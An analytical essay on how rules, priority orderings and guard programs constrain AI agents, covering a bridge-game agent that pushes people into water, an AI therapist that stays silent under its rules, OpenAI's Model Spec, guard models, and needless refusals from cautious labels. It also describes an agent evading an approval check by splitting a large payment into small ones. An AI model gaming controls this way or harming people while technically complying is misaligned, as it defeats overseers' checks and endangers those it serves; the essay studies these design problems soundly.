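The reason-based agent learned what the judge taught. It pushed people into the water only in the 44 games where its two duties conflicted. Even then it did not need to push them, because it had time to let them pass and still reach the swimmer. The other agent had learned from experience that there was time for both. It had also learned where people would fall in, and waited there.

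Dargasz argues that the ranking was still justified, since the judge did not know how quickly people drown. A further test shows a drawback of a fixed ranking. The agent started 1,000 times from a position where the duties conflicted, with an even chance that a collision would push someone in. When a swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed 456 people in and arrived in time 761 times. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it pushed in 450 and arrived in time only 413 times. The agent made the same decision despite the worse odds, because the ranking does not take them into account.

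*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models. One module derives which actions are permissible, the language model chooses among them, and a guard checks the chosen action. The paper's example is an imaginary AI therapist with a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranked rule to follow patients' wishes. A patient writes that they are going to a park to hurt themselves. Since the location is private, the therapist does nothing. An adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk, so the system adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

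Suppose the patient then sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. Nobody has ranked the patient's wishes against the duty to report, so the module allows either course and the language model decides. The rules place almost no limit on the most serious decision in the example, though they record that a conflict existed. Jahn and colleagues mention two early implementations but have not yet evaluated the full design.

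### Duties in prose

OpenAI takes a different approach in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models must respect firm safety boundaries, and OpenAI wants them to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

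The Spec does have an ordering, called the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This ranks the sources of instructions, whereas the superiority relation of defeasible deontic logic ranks individual rules. Ranking sources takes much less work. If a developer and a user each give 20 instructions, there are 400 pairs that could clash, and a designer who ranks rules one by one has to find the pairs that do. The chain of command settles all of these clashes at once by ranking the developer above the user. But it can't settle a clash between two instructions from the same user, or between honesty and care when nobody has given an instruction. A superiority relation can, if somebody has foreseen the clash.

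The best argument for prose is close to W. D. Ross's view that a person has to judge each conflict by looking at the whole situation. A model that has learned from a lot of human writing can at least attempt this. It can notice that a request is urgent or that a user is joking, even if no designer has defined either term. Prose can also explain why a value matters, which helps in cases that no example covers. Judgment should prevent behavior like that of the reason-based agent on the bridge, which pushed people in when it had time to wait.

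The best argument for formal rules is that a developer can know before an agent starts what it will be unable to do, as long as the system identifies the facts correctly, and can find out afterwards which rule decided a case. The effect of a rule written in prose depends on how the model interprets it. Earlier models often mistook permissions for obligations, and *SafePyramid* (2026), which tested ten leading language models and five specialised guard models on written safety policies, found them far from reliable when rules depended on one another. Examples can show a model how to interpret a principle, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

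A developer can use both explicit rules and the model's own judgment, and the choice for each duty depends largely on whether a program can recognise a violation. "No refunds above $50 without approval" is a good candidate for a rule because a program can check the amount and the approval, but it can't easily check whether an agent was tactful with a grieving customer.

### The labelling problem

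A prover guarantees that a conclusion follows from its rules and facts, but not that the facts are true. In Pac-Man and the Dargasz bridge example, the game supplied the facts. In an open situation, a learned model has to judge, for example, whether a message is a threat or whether a patient is confused. If the model is wrong, the prover's conclusion may be wrong too, even though every step is valid. If a rule depends on three facts and the model gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 86% of the time.

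PL-Guard made such a mistake when a user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The model estimated a 6% chance that the request was harmful and an 11% chance that the answer was, so the rule for unsafe answers gave a probability below 1% and PL-Guard allowed the answer. The logic was correct, but no fact on the list concerned other people's records or whether the user had authority to see them. Chatterji and colleagues add that the answer may have been acceptable anyway, since it directed the user to the proper government office.

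Actions need labels too. Dargasz's judge applied "do not push anyone" as a requirement to stay off the bridge while someone was on it. The agent had learned only to avoid collisions, so the two had the same duty but different standards for fulfilling it. Even precise data can mislead. If the payments policy allowed small payments without approval, an agent could avoid approval by splitting a large payment into several small ones, each correctly labeled as small.

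Designers have several replies:

- **Use only facts that a program can look up.** AgenticRei and the checks in Hong and colleagues' study mostly do this. It works well for bookings and payments but leaves out duties that depend on meaning.
- **Define labels cautiously.** The Pac-Man supervisor treated any ghost that might come within reach as within reach. For a language model, the price is more needless refusals.
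- **Keep the uncertainty.** PL-Guard passes probabilities to the prover instead of a yes or no. This helps only if a fact rated 70% likely is true about 70% of the time, and Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated theirs.
- **Ask narrow questions.** A model may find it easier to say whether a text names a third party than whether it violates a policy. *SafePyramid* found that checking rules one at a time improved results. When something goes wrong, a developer can also see which answer was mistaken.

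The last reply seems the strongest to me of these in practice, but no amount of engineering solves the problem for every policy.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output violates the policy. "Never write a program that would eventually delete the user's files" is a clear policy, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it complies. A guard can still avoid all violations by blocking every program it can't verify, including many harmless ones.

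### The problem of silence

Even perfect labels would not help in a situation that no rule covers. In most of the logics used in machine ethics, whatever no rule forbids counts as permitted. Dargasz's agent has no rule about drowning until someone criticises it, so it can walk past someone in the water and deliver its package without violating anything. The therapist that did nothing had also complied with all its rules.

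AgenticRei reverses the default, so the agent may do only what a rule explicitly permits. Von Wright warned that such a default can make compliance impossible, but AgenticRei blocks only actions, so the agent can always comply by refraining. This is a good solution for an agent with a short list of tasks. Nobody could list everything a general assistant may do, though, and the blocked small payments show how easy it is to forget something even in a short policy. The default also can't supply a missing duty to act, such as a duty to rescue a drowning swimmer.

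Broader terms leave fewer gaps. Joshi and colleagues write one ban on reading protected health information and connect it to a hierarchy of record types. When someone adds genetic test results to the hierarchy as a kind of health information, the ban covers them without a change to the policy. A designer could add an even broader duty to prevent serious harm, which would cover the swimmer and the patient in the park. But a program would then have to recognise serious harm, and labelling gets harder as terms get broader.

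Learning from criticism fills gaps in an agent's rules, but usually only after the agent has done something wrong and somebody has noticed. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot that blocks a doorway, but the therapist's first mistake could lead to a patient's death. Its designers would therefore have to look for missing rules in simulated conversations before any patient used it.

The remaining reply is to let the language model use its judgment when no rule applies, as OpenAI's Spec does. The model may well infer that it should call for help even though no rule covers drowning. A separate program can still block actions the developer has ruled out, and can pass a case to a person when no rule applies and there is time to wait.
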